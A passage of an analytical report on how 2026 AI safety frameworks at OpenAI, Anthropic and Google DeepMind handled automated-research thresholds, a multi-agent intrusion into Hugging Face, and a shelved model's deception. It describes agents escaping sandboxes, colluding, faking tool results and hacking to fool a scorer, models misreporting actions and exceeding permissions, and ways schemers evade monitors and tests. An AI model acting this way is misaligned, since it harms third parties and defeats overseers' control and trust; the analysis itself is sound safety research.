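Under its policy for this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep complete logs of critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to test Claude's tendencies systematically and pursue ambitious research on protecting its systems from the best-equipped attackers. That research had begun by April, well before the declaration, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes.

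None of these measures stops development. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". On 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The next day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) quotes an interview in which he compared this to driving at 90 miles an hour when 200 was possible. The comparison suggests slower development, but he did not announce a halt.

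It is unclear whether the policy itself now requires a delay. The requirement applies if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold, or will have one very soon. Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its overall progress, but judged that its newest released model probably did not meet it. The requirement also depends on competitors' progress and the quality of their safety measures, but METR's study covered only Anthropic.

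Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model, by the same definition, and leaves out information that readers would need to assess the risk. The declaration may therefore lead to more scrutiny even if it causes no delay, but that again depends on which model counts as highly capable.

### What an AI is anchored to when the document changes

Anthropic used three different definitions of this threshold in 2026. In February, it set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of the progress made between 2018 and 2024 into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the first.

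The difference turned out to be large. The Indian Express reports that in METR's informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but an AI that had read the February rule as being about productivity could have concluded that Anthropic was far past the threshold, when METR's estimate of progress in capabilities put the company just about at it.

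In July Anthropic ruled out another interpretation, under which AI could meet the threshold by offsetting a slowdown. If the rate of progress would have halved because good ideas were running out, but AI kept it steady, then AI would have doubled the rate from what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic excluded this case because the two effects might continue to cancel out and progress might never accelerate. An AI using the April text could reasonably have counted it.

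Anthropic had good reasons for these changes and published them. Even under the July revision, it had to declare the threshold met four months later. Still, an AI that always uses the latest version is relying on its developer's current judgment, since the developer can rewrite the test. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi makes a similar complaint about the policy as a whole, saying that Anthropic can change it at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

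An AI that kept to an old version of a framework would instead preserve mistakes that the company had since corrected, and it might demand a stop that the company no longer considered necessary. Before February, Anthropic had promised to stop training at certain thresholds unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An AI that still held to that promise would probably have concluded in November that training should stop, though the July text would have given it much weaker grounds for that conclusion.

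### The four answers for each threshold

| Question | Cyberattacks: OpenAI and Astra | Automated research: Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework name the hazard? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have a threshold? | Yes, with two alternative conditions | Yes, but Anthropic revised the definition twice in 2026 |
| Can tests show in time that the threshold is met? | In time for release, but only after staff had begun working with the model | Doubtful; Anthropic relied on a forecast |
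| Does meeting it require a stop? | Only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Only under certain competitive conditions |

A threshold check flagged both hazards, so neither counts as a miss. But an AI that read the rules literally could have gone through all of 2026 without judging whether either one called for a halt.

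## Many agents acting together: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI's cyber threshold concerns what one model can do. Several hundred agents broke into Hugging Face about seven weeks before OpenAI declared Astra Critical. An agent here is a running copy of a model that works through a task using tools such as a command line. OpenAI had intended to keep these agents apart, and nobody had asked them to attack another company.

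### From a hacking test to a real intrusion

In early July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

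The fullest account of the agents' behaviour comes from two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, but the isolation failed. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it, and within a few hours more than 50 of them were taking part. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

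Most of the early messages were questions and requests. Before long, dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks were working on shared projects, mainly to find a way to cheat that would help all of them. One agent became an organiser. It had the same task as the agent that started the board but a larger computing budget, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all assignments. Other agents often passed parts of this work on to others. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the rest. The organiser also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

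On 11 July, an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period quickly took part. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the servers. According to OpenAI, they obtained limited private data and login details for Hugging Face's internal messaging system.

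Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and made it public on 16 July. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were taking over part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI did not know until 20 July that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI (2026) said in a disclosure on 21 July that the models had been trying to steal the answers to the test, but within hours of setting up the board, the agents could already produce the correct flag for any task. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Greenblatt (2026),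 in a short summary of the investigation, gives looking for clues about the scorer as the most common reason in the agents' reasoning. Other agents were looking for answers to particular tasks, or for shared computers and credentials.

In fact, OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores at all.

The group also changed how its members behaved. In an example from OpenAI's August account, one agent held back because it reasoned that it should not harm real systems without permission. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the sender was another copy of a model and had no authority to give it. But some agents left the board after concluding that the attack was unethical, and some took steps to stop the transfer of private data.

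The investigation's counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come from stored records, but its account of motives is less certain because it relies heavily on AI summaries of AI reasoning. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on Sol, one of the models under investigation. They caught those agents making mistakes and could not rule out that Sol had misled them. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they disclosed any important removals.

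### The thresholds already in force

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on Sol, which was already available to the public. Both models had probably reached the High threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach High. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company rated GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model from the same series as Sol, as High. OpenAI had not designated any model as Critical by July, and Astra later became the first.

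When a model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires security controls during development, and safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use. These requirements do not clearly cover a group of agents in a test environment. OpenAI was not releasing the agents. Tens of thousands of agents arguably count as large-scale internal use even during a test, but the company did not treat them that way, and it deliberately left its deployment safeguards off.

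The security duty fits better because it applies during development, and OpenAI had tested its sandbox before relying on it. But testing whether a sandbox can contain agents doesn't show what thousands of them will do once some get out.

OpenAI left the safeguards off because a model that kept refusing dangerous requests would have revealed much less about what it could do. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, the company's testers use a version that almost never refuses, along with the best available supporting software. This shows roughly what a determined criminal could get out of the model. But the model is then at its most dangerous during testing, and the High safeguards for release and internal use apply only after the test has shown that they are needed.

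OpenAI had foreseen part of this. Fifteen months before the intrusion, in the 2025 framework's entry on High cyber capability, it warned that a model able to get around sandboxes or monitoring and act alone for long periods might undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. But the warning concerned one model and included no threshold for how many copies might cooperate.

The attack also raised the question of whether the models had reached Critical. The agents did something close to what the second Critical condition describes, a novel attack on hardened targets. They found previously unknown flaws, combined them and entered another company's systems without a person directing them. But the condition refers to what a model can do, and its wording does not settle whether a model meets it when 700 copies succeed by pooling their work. An AI applying the wording literally could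 defend either answer. OpenAI evidently did not consider the attack enough to reach Critical.

### Why testing one agent is not enough

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, organise multi-agent risk around three ways in which groups of agents can fail:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with compatible goals fail to work together. Two self-driving cars that both need to avoid a crash may still collide if they follow different rules about who gives way.
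- **Conflict:** agents with opposing goals end up doing damage that better bargaining could have avoided. Automated negotiators for two companies might keep answering threats with threats until a deal that suited both had collapsed.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when people are relying on them not to. Pricing programs at competing shops might keep prices high, even though no shopkeeper had agreed to fix them.

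The Hugging Face attack was mainly collusion, because the agents cooperated when OpenAI was relying on them to work separately. There was also some miscoordination and conflict. Agents duplicated one another's work, and one agent complained in a message that others were blocking its group's work and ignoring requests to pause. These failures probably slowed the attack, but that is not very reassuring, because developers are trying to make agents better at working in teams. OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate tasks and communicate, and it believes the unauthorised messages began when models carried habits from this training into settings where they were supposed to work alone.

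Running many agents would be a problem even if they never communicated. Suppose each agent has a one in a thousand chance of discovering a way out of its sandbox. A developer that tested 100 agents separately would have about a 90% chance of seeing no escape (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). If it then ran 10,000 agents, at least one would almost certainly get out. If agents can exchange messages, one that finds a way out can tell the rest, so any particular agent's chance of escaping depends on the luckiest or most capable agent in the group.

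Agents in a group also have reasons to do things that would make no sense for an agent working alone. The clearest example is the agents that deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer responded. A lone agent would learn nothing from this, because it would no longer be running when the information arrived, so a tester watching a single agent would have no reason to expect it. The message board also preserved discoveries after the agents that made them had stopped, so the work could continue for days.

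Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Their examples come mostly from the effort to fool the scorer. It is less clear that the break-in needed a group, since individual agents made the key discoveries and one very persistent agent might have managed it alone. But the group clearly made the attack bigger and more durable, and it drew in agents that might otherwise have stayed out.

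Hammond and colleagues also discuss emergent agency, in which a group develops abilities or goals that its members lack individually. The agents' division of labour is better evidence of this than their habit of calling themselves a "swarm", because dividing the work changed what they did. Models could have picked up the word "swarm" from science fiction.

Researchers have started to build tests for some of these problems. *Colosseum* (2026), for example, is about auditing collusion among agents meant to cooperate. A developer would also need to know what agents do when they are not meant to be in contact but discover one another. By 18 November, OpenAI's safety practices included a test closer to this, which checked whether isolated agents could communicate.

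### What OpenAI was not monitoring

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board during training and agents accessing the internet without permission. At the start of July, heavy agent activity knocked out a shared service. The security team repaired and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The people leading the repair did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

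OpenAI also had monitors that could read a model's reasoning and look for misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. In its statement of 18 August, the company said it had focused its monitoring on its most advanced training runs and on internal use of its best models, because it considered these the riskiest. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said more bluntly that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

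If a company decides how closely to watch a model by estimating its abilities, an estimate that is too low leads to less monitoring, which makes the mistake harder to notice. Thresholds have the same weakness if staff closely monitor only the models that have already reached one.

In the same statement, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent.

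Better monitoring would probably have stopped the attack. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded activity with its new monitoring system switched on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had by then studied the incident and knew what kind of behaviour to look for. Agents may also become better at hiding such behaviour. At least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained tool results that agents had faked. These were small, obvious tests of a method for fooling the scorer, but the same method could also fool a monitor that reads transcripts.

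For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Unlike a capability threshold, this rule does not require staff to decide how capable a model is before they stop it, and it can apply to a group of agents as easily as to one.

### Similar failures at other companies

Other companies' tests have also affected real systems. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* describes three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system because a testing company had misconfigured the environment, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*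 (2026). METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure of 80 is an allegation, and the incidents it counts may not all be break-ins. These cases are good evidence that test environments can fail to contain models, but weaker evidence about groups of agents, since one model can find an open route to the internet without help.

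### Was this a new kind of hazard?

OpenAI's cyber threshold only partly addresses the danger from agents hacking as a group. A strict enough limit on a model's hacking skill would also limit the damage a group of copies could do, and if OpenAI had stopped work at High, there would have been no attack. But OpenAI allows work to continue at High. A model would also get the same rating whether a thousand copies were working separately or sharing everything they found, even though sharing made these agents considerably more dangerous.

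Others see the intrusion as an old security problem. In the TechRadar article, a manager at the security company Forescout points out that networks have always had routes their owners did not know about, and that persistent intruders find them. Some of OpenAI's findings support this view. When the company ran the ExploitGym test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A test without impossible tasks would also have given the agents less reason to cheat. A more careful company using the same models would quite possibly have had no intrusion.

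In early July, staff blocked a route they knew about and rebuilt the service, but by 8 July the agents had found new flaws and created another message board. This is the strongest evidence that the faulty sandbox was not the only problem. OpenAI also found that severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and fixing a sandbox does not remove that tendency. Developers need better sandboxes, but they also need to know how their models behave when they meet other agents.

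The damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the argument for a halt judgment rests on what the incident revealed about the next incident. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, suggested that it might be the last warning people get.

In early July, an AI judging only by the thresholds would have found no new threshold to report and no reason to keep the tests switched off, even if it had known about the messages and the unauthorised internet access. An AI with a broader standard could have recommended waiting until someone understood how the agents were communicating. Hindsight makes that recommendation look easier than it was, but by 20 July it was hard to dispute. OpenAI suspended the use of its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could run code or reach the internet through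 tools. The threshold check would still have found nothing and missed the problem.

### The four answers for groups of agents

1. Does the framework name the hazard? No. OpenAI mentions a model escaping its sandbox and a model colluding with its overseers, but not harm from agents cooperating with one another.

2. Does it have a threshold? No. The cyber thresholds concern one model's skill, and the models in this incident had probably reached High.

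3. Can tests show in time that the threshold is met? There is no threshold to test for, and a capability test is what set off the incident. Monitoring could have given more than a day's warning.

4. Does meeting it require a stop? No. OpenAI's newer rule for serious alerts can stop a group of agents, but it applies whether or not a model has met a threshold.

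## Misalignment and scheming: the shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026, although the model had met the company's highest cyber threshold. On 28 September it shelved the release of the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing how the model had behaved in tests.

### What the tests found

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws partly on The Wall Street Journal, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted work without checking back for instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in either respect.

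Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. It had also become better at complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before the job is finished. Jain said it was still difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

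The improvement and the decline could plausibly be connected. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program, and the repair depends on a file the agent has no permission to open. A lazy agent gives up, a better one asks for permission, and an overeager one gets around the restriction and perhaps doesn't report it. If training mostly rewards finished repairs, it may encourage the overeager agent as much as the one that asks. This explanation is only a guess, and OpenAI planned to investigate what had made GPT-6.1 Astra worse.

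The findings do not establish that the model was scheming. A model can write an inaccurate report to hide something or just through carelessness, and neither account shows how often this model did each.

Neither account mentions a threshold. OpenAI had already rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, and a more capable successor would probably have had the same rating. In that case, a threshold check would have given the same result for the model OpenAI released and the one it held back. OpenAI told them apart with a separate standard for safe behaviour, which an AI could not find in the Preparedness Framework's table of thresholds.

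The standard led OpenAI to shelve a product it had planned to launch within weeks. But it applied only to release, and OpenAI kept refining the underlying model.

### How a model can get worse without crossing a threshold

Capability usually rises from one model to the next, so a model's successors normally meet any capability threshold it has met. The propensity to misbehave can rise or fall. Astra was much better than Sol at leaving tempting systems alone in OpenAI's hacking tests, but Astra's planned successor was worse than Astra at staying within its limits.

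Anthropic had a similar reversal. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models. The model more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false if it judged them fairly harmless. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about the next, so developers have to measure propensity again for every version.

Better behaviour does not necessarily mean less risk, either. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Anthropic compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but leads clients to more dangerous places.

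Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an older model attempts something harmful once in 1,000 tasks and succeeds in 1% of its attempts, or once in 100,000 tasks. Its successor makes half as many attempts but succeeds in 10% of them, so it causes harm once in 20,000 tasks, five times as often as the older model.

A capability threshold could catch this increase, because the danger comes from skill, but it would miss a model that starts making ten times as many attempts with the same skill.

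Leaving propensity out of a threshold makes sense when the danger is a criminal who steals a model or tricks it into helping. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) acknowledged that Anthropic's policy had come into force mainly to deal with this kind of misuse. But a misaligned model can use its abilities to attack because of its own inclinations, without a criminal's involvement. A threshold that ignores those inclinations cannot distinguish a trustworthy model from an untrustworthy one with the same skills.

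### What three frameworks provide

Two of the research categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, bear directly on scheming, and neither has a threshold. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least High in cybersecurity, its behaviour was still relevant to the safeguards OpenAI needed, but the framework did not define for staff how much deception was too much.

The loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework come closer, because a model reaches the middle tier only if it can reliably avoid detection. GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports probably did not qualify it for that tier, since OpenAI's testers caught them. Any threshold for concealment has this drawback, because behaviour that testers notice easily is less likely to meet it.

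For its row on misaligned AI, Anthropic can check its own records to see which systems a model can reach and how heavily staff rely on it. A model's capacity for subterfuge is harder to measure. One test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary job along with a harmful side task to see whether it can complete both without giving itself away. Earlier Claude models often mentioned the side task in their written reasoning. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's safety tests by the blogger thezvi, reports that it was much better at avoiding this. Anthropic still has to judge whether a model meets its threshold, because no particular score on such a test makes sabotage "plausible".

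In February 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added two exploratory levels for misalignment to its Frontier Safety Framework. They concern a model's stealth and its situational awareness, which is its ability to work out and use details of its own circumstances. At the first level, a model has enough of both that, without further protections, Google DeepMind could not rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The main protection it proposes is an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning. At the second level, the model could undermine control despite such a monitor, and Google DeepMind was still researching how to address that. In September 2025, it added provisions for misaligned models that could greatly speed up AI research.

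Google DeepMind's levels are the most testable of these provisions because researchers can set tasks that require stealth or situational awareness. Anthropic's row is partly testable, and OpenAI's research categories give researchers nothing to test against.

All of the levels still describe what a model could do if it were misaligned. A level for propensity might instead limit how often a model misreports its actions, to fewer than one task in 10,000. Testers would need about 30,000 runs without a false report to establish this with 95% confidence. The tasks would have to resemble the model's real work, and the model would have to behave as it would if nobody were checking.

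### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

Anthropic has no score to rely on, so it makes an extended argument. Its August 2026 risk report covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2.

Anthropic considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could make a later catastrophe more likely. The model could do safety research badly on purpose, or sabotage particular projects. It could plant flaws in code to help future misaligned models, or poison their training data. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also interfere with other AI developers or with decisions in major governments.

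The company then separates known misalignment from misalignment it may have overlooked. The unknown kind could be pervasive, appearing in most situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular ones. For each kind, the expected harm is roughly the chance that the misalignment exists, times the harm it would cause if nothing stopped it, times the chance that safeguards fail. If one of these factors is tiny, the expected harm can be small even when the others are fairly large.

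Anthropic makes eight claims to support its conclusion:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic has seen models misbehave, but believes they were trying to do well at their tasks. It had not yet examined the transcripts of an incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK's AI Security Institute.
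3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned ones, the details of its training and the results of its alignment tests.
4. The expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low. The reasons resemble those for the third claim but are weaker, because testers can more easily overlook rare behaviour. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe.
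5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment. A model would probably make several attempts, and staff would detect at least one and respond.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic has thought through the possible threats well enough.
8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, because it would be difficult to hide a capable backdoor in a model and few people would want to cause a catastrophe with one.

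The fifth claim is persuasive for models that make many attempts. If monitors catch only 5% of attempts and a model makes 50, they have about a 92% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). But a model that waits for one good opportunity has a 95% chance of avoiding detection. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on models being unable to wait for such an opportunity, or not being disposed to.

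### How much depends on the first claim

Anthropic repeatedly reasons that if a certain kind of misalignment existed, it would probably have seen signs of it. That inference is fair if models are bad at hiding things, but much weaker if they are good at it. The first claim therefore supports several of the others.

A June progress report from METR (2026) provides some direct evidence about this. One of METR's researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting in place of a misaligned model, the researcher disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had kept notes while planning, and monitors with access to those notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

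This supports Anthropic, so long as a model has to plan where monitors can read it. That may be becoming less true. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning and at completing covert side tasks. Its monitoring found no sandbagging or long-term strategic deception by the model, but these capabilities make that result less reassuring.

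Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi highlights a part of the August report about models whose reasoning had been exposed to "grading pressure". A model rewarded for reasoning that looks acceptable may learn to leave out whatever looks bad while still acting on it.

The claim about pervasive misalignment has a related weakness. Anthropic considers two of its four supporting arguments strong enough to show that such misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two only "somewhat unlikely", but together it takes them to show that it is "very unlikely". This is reasonable if the arguments fail for different reasons. Two checks that each miss one misaligned model in ten will both miss about one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but may both miss one in ten if the same talent for concealment defeats both. Anthropic's experience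 with earlier models and its alignment tests both depend on misaligned models revealing their misalignment, so their failures are not independent.

Anthropic admits much of this in four limitations:

- **Covert capabilities:** models may be better at hiding than the company believes, which would weaken most of the argument.
- **Sudden changes:** capabilities and propensities might shift abruptly as models grow, so experience with earlier models would be a poor guide.
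- **Evaluation awareness:** models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, so good behaviour in tests would prove less.
- **Context-dependent misalignment:** some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument on METR's behalf. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says they questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. Their review is a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it tests the evidence less well because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during that process.

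Anthropic's estimate of the risk has risen over time. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. In April 2026, Anthropic still called it very low for Mythos Preview, but higher than for previous models, and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August, Axios reports, the company raised its estimate to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It did not slow development broadly. An AI that checked only whether a model had met a threshold would have missed this gradual change, even though Anthropic published it.

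### When a model knows it is in a test

Evaluation awareness was already a problem in 2025. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, worked with OpenAI to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But evaluation awareness in the study, measured by how often a model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6%. When the researchers altered the models' reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they believed they were not. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

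The 20.6% figure also counts only the cases in which a model wrote that it suspected a test, so it would miss any in which a model recognised a test but didn't mention it.

The problem remained in 2026. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic had seen models recognise tests and change their behaviour in some scenarios. The company also thinks models may understand how it monitors them better than researchers realise, which would help them exploit any gaps. It is trying to make its tests more realistic, but says its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect.

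Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case to the three in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 worked out that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real. It then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation", according to Anthropic, as quoted in a letter from the office of US Representative Casar.

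People disagree about what the incidents show about the model's aims. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, and thezvi reports that Amodei accepted the company could have handled it better. The false instruction is a legitimate excuse, but a cautious person who was unsure whether an attack was real would have stopped to ask, and the model's reasoning led it to dismiss a correct warning.

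More realistic tests make it harder for a model to behave well just for the testers. But if a model learns that alarming situations usually turn out to be tests, it may mistake a real one for a test and be less careful.

### Why a scheming model can pass

The third of the four questions is whether tests can show in time that a model has met a threshold. For most hazards, the difficulty is building a good enough test. Scheming adds another difficulty, because the model has an incentive to distort the result.

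Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and that an honest model passes a behaviour test 99% of the time. A pass cuts the chance of scheming to about 1% if a scheming model would pass only 10% of the time, but only to about 9% if a scheming model recognises the test and passes 90% of the time. Running the same test again hardly helps, because a model that recognised it once will probably do so again.

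Developers can instead test whether a model is capable of scheming. If it cannot hide its actions even when told to try, its good behaviour elsewhere is much more believable. Google DeepMind's levels and Anthropic's first claim rely on this idea, which works well for weak models. But a more capable model could deliberately fail the test. thezvi argues that people should be very sceptical when a model does badly on tests of subterfuge, since failing them is in its interest.

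Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6 by having a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests for dangerous capabilities. The company thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. thezvi considers this assumption fragile, because it may fail just when models become dangerous. A smaller problem is that even if a sample of 1,000 contains no sandbagging, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

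Tests are still useful. OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive, and tests will often catch a model that is bad at scheming. But failing a test is much stronger evidence that a model is misaligned than passing is that it can be trusted, and developers who rely on threshold checks treat a pass as permission to continue.

### When the AI doing the checking is also in doubt

An AI that judges whether development is safe could be a copy of the model it is judging, or a close relative trained similarly. Developers already use AI for parts of this work. After finding the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If Claude tended to excuse a certain kind of misbehaviour, it might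 have overlooked it in the transcripts too. But it wasn't practical for people to read that many transcripts, and another company's model could have had its own flaws.

Judging by thresholds alone would make it hard for a misaligned AI to raise false alarms about vague dangers, but it would not stop the AI from staying silent about real ones. A scheming AI that knew of serious sabotage could truthfully report that no model had met a threshold.

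An AI that had to report anything suggesting danger would need to lie or leave something out to keep the same secret. People might then catch it, for example by planting evidence of sabotage and seeing whether the AI reported it. This broader duty would also produce more false alarms for people to check.

GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a poor choice for this job even if it had no hidden aims. OpenAI found that it could not rely on the model to describe its own work accurately, and a sound judgment about whether to halt depends on the AI accurately reporting what it has found.

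### The four answers for misalignment

| Question | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the framework name the hazard? | Yes, through its research categories | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have a threshold? | No | Yes, but with no fixed score | Yes, two exploratory levels |
| Can tests show in time that the threshold is met? | There is no threshold to test for | Only in part, since a capable model could hide its capacity for subterfuge | Somewhat better, but a capable model could hide its stealth |
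| Does meeting it require a stop? | No | No; Anthropic argues that the remaining risk is low | No; the first response is to monitor the model's reasoning |

It is debatable whether GPT-6.1 Astra counts as a miss. The published evidence is a good reason to keep the model from customers but a weaker reason to pause development, because it does not show how serious the deception was or what caused it. An AI judging only by OpenAI's thresholds would have had no new objection even to releasing the model.

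## AI systems used inside the company: the handover of AI research to agents

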